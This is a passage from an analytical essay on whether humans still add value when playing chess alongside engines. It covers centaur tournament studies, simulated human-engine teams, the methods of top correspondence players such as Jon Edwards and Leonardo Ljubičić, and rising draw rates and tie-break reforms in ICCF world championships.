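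The study traced 12 of the 20 people in its sample who had won centaur or engine tournaments. Ten of the 12 had studied computer science, data science or software engineering and worked in one of those fields. Only six had an official chess rating, with an average of 1994. According to *centaur chess brings out best in humans* (2015), the team behind Intagrand, which won the Freestyle Battle, consisted of a software developer, a data analyst and a mathematician, none of whom considered themselves an accomplished player. ZackS had been a similar case in 2005.

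Strong players might have failed to win only because they didn't enter. The average rating of centaur players in the sample fell from 2462 in 2005 to 1928 by 2014. The researchers think strong players left because their skill had stopped giving them an advantage. They reran the analysis on 2005 to 2008, when the field was still strong, and got similar results. A lack of good players is therefore a less likely explanation for the main finding, although this check doesn't rule out the small benefit in avoiding losses.

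### Choosing and tuning engines

Krakowski and colleagues looked for an explanation of how people add value in engine tournaments but found none. They suggest that entrants kept their settings secret. Entrants had some reason to, since engine events could carry substantial prizes. Steamhammer's *Final Report on Infinity Chess Team Cup 2015* put the prizes in one contest between teams of engines at €24,000. Krakowski and colleagues take the lack of an explanation as a sign that the skill was hard to copy, but one would also expect it if the differences in results came mostly from hardware.

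Centaur players were more forthcoming. Nickel listed six ways in which a person could still improve the analysis in 2014:

- managing the clock;
- analyzing critical lines more deeply;
- deciding whether the engine should compute one line or several;
- comparing different programs;
- choosing between moves that the engine scores as equal;
- applying knowledge of chess structures.

Only the last of these is mainly chess knowledge, though recognizing a critical line or preferring one of several equal moves also takes some. Choosing how many lines the engine computes is a more technical decision, and a bad choice can weaken play, since Stockfish loses a lot of strength when it has to compute three lines in the time for one.

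The choice of engine also depended on the position. Of the 21 entrants who answered Nickel's survey, 18 used Stockfish, 14 Houdini and 12 Komodo. Players typically said that Stockfish was the best at tactics, Houdini was the most reliable in quiet positions, and Komodo had the most endgame knowledge. This may be why Krakowski and colleagues found no effect of engine type. If nearly everyone has the same three programs, the useful skill is knowing which one to trust when their evaluations differ, and recording which engine a player used doesn't measure that skill.

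Players did much of the tuning before the game. An opening book is a file of prepared moves that an engine can play without calculating. Alvin Alcala of the Philippines, who finished second in the Freestyle Battle as "maximus", assembled a huge database of games by people, engines, correspondence players and centaurs. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how he bought two PCs to tune his book and tested the changes by entering it in engine tournaments. He also took advantage of how predictable unattended engines are. Before playing an engine called Akhtar, he had seen another player beat its French Defence, so he prepared for the same opening. On move 3 he chose a pawn advance that he thought gave better winning chances against an engine than his usual move.

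Alcala's choice of pawn move was a chess decision, and he had his own reason for it. Testing the book was closer to engineering, because he could keep whatever scored well without understanding why. Krakowski and colleagues' score can't distinguish chess skill from engineering skill, since both would have improved his results.

### Simulated centaurs

Tournament results also can't separate the skill of having good ideas from the skill of knowing when to trust them. Shoresh and Loewenstein separated the two skills by building a centaur entirely out of software. One member of the team was Maia, a neural network trained on human games. The version they used plays at about 1900 and predicts the move a person played a little over half the time. The other member was Leela. Neither searched ahead, so each gave the move its network ranked highest. When they agreed, the team played that move. When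 they disagreed, a third component, the selector, chose between their moves.

In the first experiment, Leela's network was about as strong as Maia. The opponent was Stockfish 11, limited to a search depth of 1. Each team played 1,000 games, one with each color from each of 500 opening positions. The last column below shows the scores as Elo differences, calculated with the usual formula.

| Who chose the moves | Score | Elo gain over Maia alone |
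|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35.2% | −36 |
| Maia alone | 40.0% | 0 |
| Expert selector, depth 1 | 47.8% | +55 |
| Expert selector, best result | 50.1% | +71 |
| Learned selector | 54.4% | +101 |
| Near-ideal selector | 79.9% | +311 |

The expert selector was Stockfish 14, which evaluated the two suggested moves and chose the better one. It would have scored 94.2% against the same opponent by playing its own moves at depth 15. As a selector, it scored at most 50.1%, and searching more deeply improved its results only slightly.

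Shoresh and Loewenstein think this happens because the expert rates each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. Suppose one of two moves wins only if the player then finds five difficult moves in a row, while the other keeps a small, safe advantage. The expert will choose the first, but Maia and Leela will probably miss one of the five moves and lose.

The learned selector avoided this by training on the actual team's results. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed, the researchers played out the game from both moves, with the current version of the selector making the later choices, and trained the next version on the outcomes. The selector had to choose which player to follow from the position alone, without seeing the suggested moves, but it still did better than the much stronger expert.

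The near-ideal selector is harder to interpret. For each of the two moves, it simulated the rest of the game against the real opponent, with the better team member playing on alone, and kept the move that led to the better result. Shoresh and Loewenstein take its 79.9% to mean the team had a lot of unused potential. But some of that potential must come from knowing the opponent's replies in advance. A selector with that knowledge would gain from almost any second player who chose different moves, even one with no special insight. They didn't test a team of two engines, which would have helped show how much of the gain depended on one member being humanlike.

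### When one partner is much stronger

The partners in real centaurs are unequal in strength, so Shoresh and Loewenstein repeated the experiment with three progressively stronger Leela networks and the same Maia. They also strengthened the opponent each time, so that Leela alone always scored about 50%. With the weakest of the three networks, the expert selector now did better than the learned one, and both still made the team better than Leela alone. With the two stronger networks, neither did. The near-ideal selector still improved the team's results considerably, while rarely choosing Maia's moves.

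This suggests that the weaker player still had something to offer in a few positions, but that the selectors couldn't tell which ones. Proposing a good move is therefore a separate skill from recognizing when to use it, and poor recognition limited these unequal teams. A club player might suggest the right plan against the engine's advice once in a game, but unless they can tell that occasion from the many others when they disagree and are wrong, they will do better to let the engine decide.

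The researchers found no simple rule that predicted which player the learned selector would choose. They compared positions where it preferred Maia with those where it preferred Leela, using 15 familiar features such as material, pawn structure and the king's freedom to move. None made much difference alone. When they trained a simpler selector that added up such features with fixed weights, it chose the same player every time. The old advice to trust people on strategy and machines on tactics would not have worked for this pair.

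The learned selector picked up some chess without being given the rules. Its network gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to other pieces. But it gave no special weight to the squares involved in Maia's or Leela's preferred moves, so it doesn't seem to have been predicting those moves and judging them. Such weights are only an indirect clue to how a network decides. Shoresh and Loewenstein cautiously conclude that a person with no chess knowledge would probably fail as a centaur. This is compatible with the tournament data, in which even the modest players knew far more than the rules.

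A related experiment supports the idea that a move's value depends on who has to follow it up. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues paired strong engines with a version of Maia that plays like a weak amateur. In one format, a coin toss before each move decided which partner would make it. An engine designed to allow for its partner's likely moves scored only 14% against Leela in normal chess, but it was the better partner, scoring 66.5% against a team led by Leela. However, the designed engine had models of everyone in the game, which no human centaur has.

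All of this evidence comes from engines much weaker than today's. The tournament data end in 2017, before Stockfish used a neural network, and the simulated teams used a version of Leela that didn't search, against opponents limited to a search depth of 10 or less. No real people took part in the simulations, and each learned selector suited one team and one opponent. Only seven of the 84 bodies of research that Ciancarini and Pareschi reviewed tested for synergy, so there is little evidence from after 2017.

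### Replacing the person

The two studies suggest that, for the engines of that period, the answer to the replacement test depends on who the replacement is. A stronger player who had never prepared an engine would probably have had worse results than an experienced operator like Alcala. An equally experienced operator rated 200 points below him would have changed the results much less, perhaps adding a few losses. The operator could therefore affect the result even if their chess judgment wasn't the main reason.

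The answer also depends on what the replacement inherits. If a newcomer takes over Alcala's computers and tuned opening book, much of Alcala's contribution remains, but it is lost if the newcomer has to build a book from scratch. In engine tournaments, replacing the people after the game has started changes nothing, while replacing them a month earlier might change the opening, the settings and the result.

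Someone who contributes in this way can still fail the own-reason test on every move. An operator who has tried a setting in hundreds of games has good reason to trust the moves the engine suggests with it. But that reason would apply equally to any other move the engine might have suggested, so it doesn't give the operator a reason to prefer this one.

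## How does a correspondence player arrive at a move with engines running?

Freestyle players did much of their work before the game because they had so little time during it. Günes had three and a half minutes to question his engines' score of 0.00, while a correspondence player can spend weeks checking a score like that. Three strong players have described how they use this time: Jon Edwards of the United States, who won the 32nd world championship in 2022; Leonardo Ljubičić of Croatia, who won the 28th; and Wolff Morrow, a former US champion.

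### The rules and the clock

In rated games, where engines are always allowed, the standard ICCF clock gives each player 50 days for every 10 moves, and unused days carry over. The server counts only full days, so a reply within 24 hours uses no time. After 20 days on one move, each further day counts double, so a move that takes 23 days uses 26 days of clock time. Players can also stop their clocks for up to 45 days of leave a year.

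Players in a world championship final have five days a move, but each has 16 games to think about because all 17 players meet at once. In the second part of *Better than an engine*, a 2016 interview, Ljubičić says he spends two or three hours on correspondence chess on weekdays and five or six on Saturdays and Sundays, or 20 to 27 hours a week. Edwards worked 12-hour days for years, according to *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* (Carter, 2022). In *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), Morrow warns that people who take on too many games slip into "parroting the engine", and admits that he has done it himself.

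Some organizers restrict human help more than computer help. CCLA bars players from consulting one another even in games that allow engines, so a partnership like ZackS couldn't enter.

### Choosing the opening

Before the first move, Ljubičić collects as many of an opponent's games as he can find and merges them into two opening trees, one for each color. A tree shows which moves the opponent has played in each position and how often. He then looks for a weak line that the opponent is likely to repeat.

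In his championship final, Ljubičić found nothing to attack in the way Zdenek Straka answered 1.e4, but he found a promising line after 1.d4. *Better than an engine* (Fischer, 2016) prints his notes to the game. When he played his first move, he was already hoping for the position that arose after his 21st. He hadn't analyzed it fully, but he had a hunch about it because White's pieces would all be active, while Black would be cramped and have his king stuck in the middle. He therefore had his own reason for choosing 1.d4, though the engine would have shown him if the line simply lost.

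A player may also reject the engine's top-rated opening move because of the opponent. *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) describes a 2016 qualifying game against Arild Haugen in which the engines rated a quiet pawn move highest on move 9. Edwards retreated a knight instead, because Haugen had met that retreat before in a way that Edwards had prepared for. He thought his preparation gave him active play, but not a winning position. The win qualified him for the world final.

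With Black in that final, by contrast, he chose long forcing lines in which the computer could find a clear path to a draw, and by his own account he let it do so. He chose the aim and the opening, but the engine essentially chose many of the later moves. All eight games ended in draws.

In a late 2025 interview on the podcast Back in America, Edwards says that people no longer contribute much to the opening, because a huge Chinese database rates the moves in each position up to about move 20. Players can still choose among the sound openings, and Edwards thinks this choice matters a great deal.

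### From the first engine run to a decision

Once the game leaves the databases, the player needs candidate moves. In the comments on his interview, Ljubičić said he starts with both his own ideas and the engine's. If he can see a plan, he follows it and has the engine check for oversights, but he also runs the engine for a long time to see which moves he has missed.

Ljubičić advises against leaving the engine alone for hours and then reading off its choice, because how the score changes during the search is informative. On move 30 against Straka, White had an extra bishop, but Black had dangerous pawns. The engines suggested moves such as bringing the rook across to the open a-file. Ljubičić noticed that White's score didn't improve as they searched deeper, and took this as a sign that White needed a different approach. He brought his king towards the center instead, and soon gave up a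 pawn to get it there. A few moves later, he couldn't find a clear win, but the engines gradually calculated one.

The player next looks at moves the engine has rejected, since some of them only look bad. For this, Ljubičić mainly uses a command called "Next Best", which makes the engine set aside its first choice and search for the best alternative. Morrow keeps a notepad with separate sections for pawn moves, knight moves, bishop moves and so on, and records his analysis of each. He also makes the engine examine moves that neither he nor the engine had considered. This thoroughness is useful but takes patience more than chess judgment, and a simple program could do part of it.

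The player's judgment matters more in deciding which rejected lines to examine at length. Suppose an engine gives move A +0.30 and move B −2.50, because B seems to lose a bishop. The player enters B anyway, plays out the next few moves and finds that the engine now scores White at +3.00. It had missed a strong move for White at the end of the line. But Black may have a better move earlier in the line, so the player steps back one move at a time and has the engine search for alternatives. If the best of them leaves White at +0.50, B is worth +0.50 and is better than A. This is the minimax rule again, except that a person chooses some of the branches.

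Edwards's best-known opening idea began with a bishop move to d3 on move 12 of a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. Engines rated the move poorly because Black can trap a white knight at the edge of the board a few moves later. Edwards saw that White could then sacrifice the bishop on h7, next to Black's king, with a winning attack. When he set up the position after the sacrifice and let the engines search deeply, they also evaluated it as winning for White. Searching from move 12, they still rated the idea poorly after days. Lobanov avoided the main line on move 14 but lost anyway.

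Edwards had written a book about this kind of bishop sacrifice, so he knew what to look for and could use the engine to check whether it worked in this position. Someone who didn't know the pattern would have had little reason to spend days on a line that appeared to lose a knight.

Comparing engines is another way to find doubtful scores, but these players disagree with some of the freestyle entrants about how useful it is. Ljubičić advises against changing engines often. His ordinary rating was about 2200, and he says that if he used several engines rated above 3300, he would have to judge between engines far stronger than he is. He would rather learn which kinds of position one engine handles badly.

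A player can also compare engines without judging anything. Random Posts (2025) describes giving up correspondence chess because it was no fun to watch one engine play another. The blogger tried again the next year, using a method described in *Using Let's Check in Fritz* (Random Posts, 2026). The blogger ran Swordfish, a variant of Stockfish, alongside an unrelated engine called Reckless, and played their move if they agreed. If they disagreed, Stockfish decided. A player who follows this rule only approves the engines' moves, however much thought went into the rule. Stockfish also isn't a neutral tiebreaker, since Swordfish is derived from it.

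Finally, the player has to stop analysing. Ljubičić lets the engine finish the depth it is working on and, if he is unsure, sleeps on the move, which uses no clock time because of the 24-hour allowance. Edwards took about five days a move in his longest game, which is the rate the standard clock provides. When he ran low on time, he repeated the position twice, which brought him closer to his next block of days without much new analysis.

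More time doesn't always settle the choice. Morrow says the best move isn't always the one with the highest score. Edwards thinks it would be "daft" to take the top move arbitrarily when several have nearly the same score. In blocked positions, he studies grandmaster games with the same pawn structure and chooses a move that fits a plan.

### Edwards against Cruzado Duenas

*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) gives a good example of a plan beating an engine's score. Edwards played White against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, a strong player rated 2594. After Black's 20th move, each side had a queen, two rooks, a bishop and six pawns. White's bishop was on the light squares and Black's was on the dark squares.

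Engines of the time recommended that White castle with 21.0-0, and a 2014 book on the opening gave only that move. Castling led to an ending without rooks in which White was a pawn ahead, and the engines scored the pawn as an advantage. But Black could put his pieces on dark squares in front of White's pawns and leave them there. White's bishop moved only on light squares, so it couldn't help drive them away. Black therefore had a fortress, and White couldn't win despite the extra pawn.

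Edwards played 21.Rb5, moving a rook to a square where Black could take it. Black took it, and White recaptured with a pawn. This gave White a passed pawn on b5, meaning that no black pawn could block or capture it on its way to becoming a queen. Over the next few moves each side captured one more pawn, and the material stayed level.

Counting material, White was worse off than if he had castled, which would have left him a pawn up. The important difference was that both sides still had a rook. A rook can attack squares of either color, so Black could no longer rely on a wall of pieces on dark squares. After the queens were traded, Black's king had to guard against the passed pawn on one side of the board, while White's king went up the middle and around to the other side, where it captured a pawn on move 66. By the time Black took the passed pawn, on move 74, White had won three others.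 Black resigned three moves later.

Edwards had a reason for the move that was independent of the engine. He knew that endings with opposite-colored bishops are often drawn when no other pieces remain, and that adding rooks can make them winnable. He probably also made a difference by the replacement test, because another player with the same book and engine would most likely have castled.

It is harder to say how much the engines missed, because Edwards doesn't name the engine, give its scores for the two moves, or say how long he let it run. His win doesn't prove that 21.Rb5 was winning by force, since Black may have had a better defense somewhere in the next 56 moves. Edwards had also prepared the move well before the game, as he had against Lobanov, so in both cases the important decision came from earlier research and not from how he used the engine during play.

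### The long plan against Osipov

Edwards most often cites a game he didn't win, which he played as White against Sergey Osipov of Russia in the world final. He chose an unusual opening that Osipov had once handled inaccurately. By move 21, the pawns in the center were blocking one another and neither side could easily open the position, which was what Edwards wanted.

Edwards then worked backwards from a position he wanted to reach. He wanted Black's b-pawn to advance to b3, deep in White's half of the board, where it would jam against White's pawns and close that side completely. White's king could then shelter in the corner behind the pawns, and both rooks could move to the g-file to support a breakthrough on the other side. When he set up this position, the engine's evaluation confirmed that it was winning.

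Osipov had no reason to help. Pawns can't move backwards, so each advance would be a permanent concession, and Edwards had to force it. He first threatened to open that side of the board with his own b-pawn. Osipov prevented this on move 29 by pushing his a-pawn to a4, where it became a target. Edwards then rearranged his pieces until the attack on that pawn forced Osipov to protect it by moving his b-pawn from b6 to b5. Two more forced steps would take the b-pawn to b3.

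Edwards had a deadline, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The ICCF lets a tablebase win override this rule, but this game had far too many pieces for a tablebase. The count started after Black's pawn move on move 33. Edwards tracked it on a whiteboard while Osipov moved his pieces back and forth, trying to delay him. Black pushed the b-pawn to b5 on move 71, after 37 full moves without a capture or a pawn move.

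The engine was little help in choosing between moves during this stretch. Edwards told Carter that it scored the position at about +0.30 whatever either side played. More than a dozen moves often shared the same evaluation, even after runs of five days or more. This isn't surprising, because it took 37 moves by each side, or 74 plies, to gain just one of the three pawn steps. If the search doesn't reach a plan's benefit, the evaluation gives no basis for choosing a move that helps the plan over one that does nothing.

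Edwards still used the engine to confirm that the position he wanted was winning, and he used it repeatedly to compare possible squares for his pieces. It presumably also kept him from blundering on the way. But it had not shown that he could force Osipov to allow that position.

Edwards could not carry out his plan. In the journal article, he says he thought he could force the next pawn step, but that it would take more than 50 moves, so he tried something else. In the magazine article and in Carter's interview, he says he changed course because a tempting tactical chance came up on move 79. Both explanations may be true. White got a strong passed pawn in the center, but Osipov held the draw on move 119.

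Edwards also had doubts about move 18, when he put a rook on c1. He soon had to exchange his dark-squared bishop, which he later missed. He told Carter that the rook move might have been his only error and that he could have kept the bishop by putting the rook on d1. Engines reject that alternative at high depth. If Edwards is right, he should have overridden them here too, but nobody has shown that putting the rook on d1 would have won.

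Another person using Edwards's computers would almost certainly have played different moves in this game, because the engine scored so many moves as equal, but that may not have changed the result. Edwards spent thousands of hours on the game, while Osipov answered nearly every move within a day, and they drew. Edwards describes Osipov's defense as "amazing" and human, but quick replies with a good engine might have been enough to hold the position.

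### Examples chosen by the winners

These stories call for skepticism because the players selected the games themselves, usually for an idea that had worked. None of them has published a list of the times they made an engine examine a move it had rejected and the move turned out to be bad, though there must have been many. Without a record of those failures, the stories show that a person can sometimes improve on the engine's first choice, but not how often.

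Edward Labate, who had played correspondence chess for more than 20 years before engines took over, commented on Ljubičić's interview that Ljubičić wouldn't draw a single game without his engine. Labate may well be right, but that would only show that Ljubičić plays better with an engine than without one (augmentation). He and the engine together could still play better than the engine alone (synergy).

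A more serious problem is that the examples are old. Ljubičić played Straka in 2013 and Edwards played Lobanov in 2017, both before Stockfish had a neural network. Edwards also dates the Cruzado Duenas game to before neural engines arrived. Some of the confidence of that period looks doubtful now too. In 2018, Morrow doubted that engines like Leela could catch up with the knowledge in correspondence databases, but Stockfish's developers now use Leela to help train their own network.

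The draw with Osipov is the only example here from after the change. Edwards also won two games in that final, but they add little support to his case. One opponent entered the wrong move and lost a piece. The other, Steffen Bock, finished last with 13 losses in 16 games. In the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, someone checked a couple of Bock's losses with Stockfish and found that the final positions were even, so Bock may have stopped playing. It therefore isn't clear that Edwards outplayed anyone in the event that made him champion, although he did have to qualify for it and get through 16 games without a loss.

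Edwards accepts much of this. In the journal article, he treats his wins against Cruzado Duenas and Lobanov as from an earlier period, and says that the new engines changed everything. He thinks a human player's main remaining hope may be slow maneuvering in fixed pawn structures, as in his game against Osipov. He sounded more optimistic in the magazine article from the same year, where he insisted that the best computers had not simply prevailed.

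By late 2025 he was describing three ways to win a top-level game: the opponent dies, the opponent enters the wrong move, or the player steers the game into one of those fixed structures. He told Back in America that he would like to think a person still adds something, at least for the next one to four years, but that it now takes "a manic human being to make a difference".

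## Do a correspondence player's decisions still affect the result?

In the last completed world championship final, the only wins resulted from a player's death. The 33rd final ran from November 2022 to August 2025, and each of its 17 players met all the others. According to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025), 126 of the 136 games were drawn. The other ten were wins against Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion who died during the event. The ten players who won those games now share the title.

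The tie-breaks couldn't separate them. ICCF first counts wins, and each of the ten had one. It then uses the Sonneborn-Berger score, which adds the final scores of the opponents a player beat to half the scores of those the player drew with. Each champion had beaten Dronov, who finished on 3 points, and had drawn with nine players on 8.5 points and six on 8:

$$3 + \tfrac{1}{2}(9 \times 8.5 + 6 \times 8) = 65.25$$

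The last tie-break is the results between the tied players, who had all drawn with one another.

The six players on 8 points had drawn all their games, including the one with Dronov. They missed the title by half a point, apparently because their games with him were already over when he died.

### From twelve wins to none

Finals used to be much more decisive. According to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Hans Berliner of the United States won the 5th final with 12 more wins than losses and finished three points ahead of the field. The table uses CCLA's counts up to the 32nd final and Tani's reports after that. CCLA's counts leave out a few early games whose moves are lost.

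| Final | Years | Draws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 49 of 132 | 37% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 52 of 120 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 74 of 136 | 54% |
| 22nd | 2007–2010 | 80 of 136 | 59% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 101 of 136 | 74% |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 120 of 136 | 88% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 127 of 136 | 93% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 121 of 136 | 89% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 119 of 136 | 88% |
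| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 126 of 136 | 93% |
| 34th | 2024– | all of about 57 finished | 100% |

The 34th final began in December 2024 with only 15 players, because ICCF couldn't find 17 qualified people who wanted to play. By August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, all in draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

Most of the rise in draws came before the neural-network engines that Edwards says changed everything. The ICCF (2011) Congress already had a discussion called "Draws in Modern CC". By the 30th final, which ended a year before Stockfish had a neural network, 93% of games were draws.

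The more recent change is in the few games that still have a winner. The forum post *32nd iccf wc statistics* counts 17 decisive games in the 32nd final, including Bock's 13 losses. Of the 120 games that didn't involve Bock, 116 were draws. A clerical error decided one of the other four, giving Edwards one of his two wins, so better play decided at most three of the 120 games, and it decided none in the 33rd final.

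### Why strong engines draw

Chess is very probably a draw with best play, so a player can win only if the opponent makes a serious mistake. According to The Spectator Australia (2022), Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote that all experts accepted this. Even so, 75% of the games in his 1886 title match had a winner, compared with fewer than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches. Modern players make far fewer mistakes, and engines make fewer still.

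A rough calculation shows how rare losing mistakes have become in correspondence chess. Suppose every move has the same chance $p$ of turning a drawn position into a lost one, and the opponent always takes advantage. If the two players make $n$ moves between them, the chance of a draw is

$$P(\text{draw}) = (1-p)^n$$

Games in the 32nd final lasted 42 moves per player on average, so $n$ is 84. If games in the 5th final were about as long, its draw rate implies one losing mistake in 85 moves. The draw rate in the 32nd final, excluding Bock's games, implies one in about 2,500. The real error rate in the 1960s was probably higher than one in 85, because players often failed to punish mistakes. When Edwards checked his own old games with neural-network engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them.

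Players also have fewer chances to make mistakes, because databases cover the opening and tablebases give the result of many endings. A player may need to find new moves only in the middle of the game. In the 32nd final, 17 games ended when they reached a position that the tablebases give as a draw.

A small advantage usually isn't enough to win. When Stockfish plays itself from +1.00, the side with the advantage wins only half the games, so from +0.30 the defender can usually make small inaccuracies and still draw. This is why the organizers of engine-only contests choose unbalanced openings. A game that starts near +1.00 is close to the line between a draw and a win, so a slightly better move can change the result. To keep the contest fair, each engine plays both sides of the opening.

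### Free choices and choices that matter

A player can make their own choices even when those choices don't affect the result, so a game that would be drawn whatever the player did isn't necessarily one in which the engine made all the decisions.

Suppose a player has 12 legal moves, of which five hold the draw and seven lose. Let $q_m$ be the chance that the player picks move $m$, and $v_m$ the average score after it, with a draw worth ½. The expected score is

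$$E = \sum_m q_m v_m$$

If the player only considers the five drawing moves, every $v_m$ in the sum is ½, so $E$ is ½ regardless of which moves the player prefers. The engine rules out the seven losing moves, but it scores the other five at 0.00, which doesn't help the player choose among them. A player who chooses the knight move because it suits a plan has made a real choice, even though the other four would also have drawn.

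Now suppose that only one of the 12 moves holds the draw, so choosing it is worth half a point. If the engine finds that move in a second, anyone using the engine will play it, so replacing the player doesn't change the result here either.

A person therefore affects the result mainly when the moves differ in value and the engine doesn't make the difference clear. Edwards's rook move against Cruzado Duenas was probably such a case. These positions become rarer as engines improve, while positions with several equally good moves remain common. So players may still make many choices of their own and almost never change a result.

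The scores depend on the opponent as well. A move that an engine scores at 0.00 may set problems that a careless opponent, or one with a slow computer, fails to solve, which makes it worth slightly more than ½ in practice. The difference nearly disappears against someone who checks every move for days with a strong engine. Edwards's long maneuvers against Osipov gave Black many chances to go wrong, but the game was a draw.

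It is harder to tell how often players use this freedom. ICCF's *Prediction Criterion System* (2024), which describes a tie-break based on predicting the opponent's moves, recommends counting predictions only up to move 40, because after that many moves usually lead to the same draw and guessing the right one depends too much on luck. This suggests that opponents don't all play the same engine move in these positions. But engines can give different answers on different computers, so the variety may come from the machines rather than the players' own reasons.

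### Signs that players still differ

Mainly strong players draw nearly all their games. ICCF (2025) bases its rating formulas on the finding that strong players draw with one another more often than weaker players do. The statistician Mark Glickman developed the rating system, which ICCF commissioned in 2021, and *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) demonstrates the method on a large set of ICCF games. Glickman told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the chance of a draw predicted by earlier models didn't depend on how strong the players were.

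Some correspondence players still beat others fairly regularly. This is evidence that the player makes some difference even when engines are legal, but chess judgment may not be the reason. Weaker players may have slower computers, take on too many games or run out of time, and some may not use an engine at all.

Correspondence players disagree about why some of them do better than others. In the forum thread *Purpose of correspondence chess in modern era* (2021), Jef Kaan described someone who had played in ICCF events for a year and still found it hard even to draw with higher-rated opponents. Kaan thought an engine was enough for good drawing chances, but winning took more thorough analysis. Brian D. Smith, who had reached a rating of 2399 about 20 years earlier, replied that someone with the talent of an 1800-rated player could now play like a 2800 with enough computing power. Both could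 be right if the difference comes mostly from equipment and patience.

Large rating gaps are also weaker evidence than they seem. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 2600 is expected to score 76% against one rated 2400. If they keep drawing, the higher-rated player loses points and the gap closes. ICCF's formula uses a higher expected draw rate for strong players, so their opponents' ratings have less effect on how much their own ratings change. A gap between two top players who always draw can therefore last longer, even if neither can beat the other.

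CCLA's table counts 14 "upsets" in the 5th final, but only seven among the 179 decisive games in the nine finals from the 24th to the 32nd. The low number is weak evidence that the better player usually wins these games. The counts go back to 1950, before Elo ratings existed, so they probably compare the players' final places. In a tournament full of draws, one win is usually enough to put the winner ahead of the loser, so upsets would probably be rare even if accidents decided most games.

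Titles have become more common even as wins have become rarer. ICCF awarded 841 new titles in the 14 months to May 2026 (Frerichs, 2026, *Report of the Qualifications Commissioner to the ICCF Congress 2026*). It awarded 462 in the previous 12 months and 347 in the year before that (Frerichs, 2025, *Report of the Qualifications Commissioner to the ICCF Congress*). The monthly average rose from about 39 to about 60 in the latest period. The number of new grandmasters rose from two to 14 to 27 over the three periods.

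Players can earn these titles without winning many games. The titles are awarded for norms, which are results at least as good as would be expected from a player with the title's minimum rating against the same opponents. If the opponents' ratings are around that minimum or above it, drawing every game is roughly enough. The figures therefore show that many players can score about evenly in strong events, but not that their decisions win games.

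Entries show that people still want to play, though the trend is mixed. The world championship preliminaries attracted 221 players in 2026, up from 180 in 2025. Tournaments that offer norms had 1,086 players in 2024 and 1,000 in 2025. They had 406 in the first half of 2026, down from 504 in the first half of 2025. ICCF has postponed the 35th final until 2027 in the hope of finding 17 players.

### What the reforms would give back

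Since January 2026, ICCF has had adjudicators decide the unfinished games of a player who dies, provided the player had made a move in the event and had not already lost a game on time. The rule makes results fairer, but it also removes a source of wins. All ten wins in the 33rd final came from such games, and adjudication would probably have turned them into draws, leaving all 17 players level.

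ICCF's rules also require a player to have more wins than losses to take first place or earn a title. If the remaining games in the 34th final are all draws, nobody will meet this condition, although the event began under an earlier edition of the rules. Tournaments that use the prediction tie-break are exempt.

Marjan Šemrl of Slovenia, the 24th world champion, proposed the prediction tie-break. From move 11 to move 40, players must enter at least one conditional move with each move they make. A conditional move is a guess at the opponent's reply, together with the player's answer to it. If the opponent makes that reply, the player scores a prediction point. Players can enter a whole line at once, so correctly predicting five replies in a row scores five points. In a drawn game, the player with more prediction points gets one tie-break point, and Black gets it if they are equal. The winner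 of a decisive game gets the tie-break point automatically.

Šemrl hoped to end the routine of turning on the engine, walking the dog for a few hours and copying the engine's move to the server. The system makes some choices matter that otherwise wouldn't. If five moves hold the draw, a player can choose the one the opponent is least likely to have predicted. All the games finished by June 2024 in ICCF's test tournament were draws, but the prediction scores still separated the players.

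It is unclear whether the prediction system for the Janko Bohak Memorial, an open tournament, rewards human judgment. An engine's main line already predicts both sides' moves, and a player can copy it into the prediction form. If most opponents follow their engines, the player with the faster computer may predict their moves better. The rules, set out in ICCF's *Prediction Criterion System*, date from October 2025, so there has been little time to see whether judgment or computing power matters more.

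Another experiment changes what a draw is worth. Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist, devised a tie-break that scores a win 5–0, a draw with equal material 2–2 and a draw in which one player has extra material 3–1. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) announced a 78-game test among 13 strong players on ICCF's server, starting that November. Nickel estimated that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments are now draws.

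Under this system, a player might reasonably choose a different move. Edwards rejected castling against Cruzado Duenas because it led to a drawn ending with an extra pawn, but that ending would earn a 3–1 score. Engines normally treat all draws as equal, so the player would have to decide when to keep extra material and when to risk it for a win, at least until someone wrote an engine for the new scoring. A reader of Nickel's article objected that the side with less material is sometimes winning, and that players would stop making sacrifices.

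A third approach, borrowed from engine contests, is to start games from unbalanced openings. In *ICCF tries to value draws*, a forum thread that Uski began in 2025, Kaan pointed to a new ICCF tournament that does this. Harvey Williamson, who was taking part, was glad to be in an event without the usual mass of draws. Starting near the line between a draw and a win should make more of the players' decisions affect the result. It should also make computing power matter more, and the organizers choose the opening instead of the players.

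Chess960, by contrast, gives the player more to do in the opening, because ordinary opening databases are almost no help. But the engine can still analyze from the first move, and two strong engines may still keep the game even. ICCF's 2026 rules set up a world championship in this variant, with a first final for 15 or 17 of its highest-rated players.

In the latest Chess960 result, Iurii Koshmak won a seven-player World Cup final in June with 7.5 points from 12 games, ahead of players on 7 and 6.5 (ICCF, 2026). Several players had lost games on time, which ICCF reports "significantly disturbed" the final standings. Some games were clearly decisive, but it's unclear from the scores alone whether better moves decided them.

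Banning engines would give the player the most control. Organizers can do this only in unrated tournaments, according to *Hlavni zavery Kongresu ICCF 2025* (2025), a Czech summary of the Congress's decisions. Such a ban is very hard to enforce when players have days for each move and play at home, with their own computers at hand.

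## Can a player judge an engine move they could not have found?

A player who could not have found a move may still be able to check it. Some engine moves are like a sudoku, which takes far longer to solve than to check.

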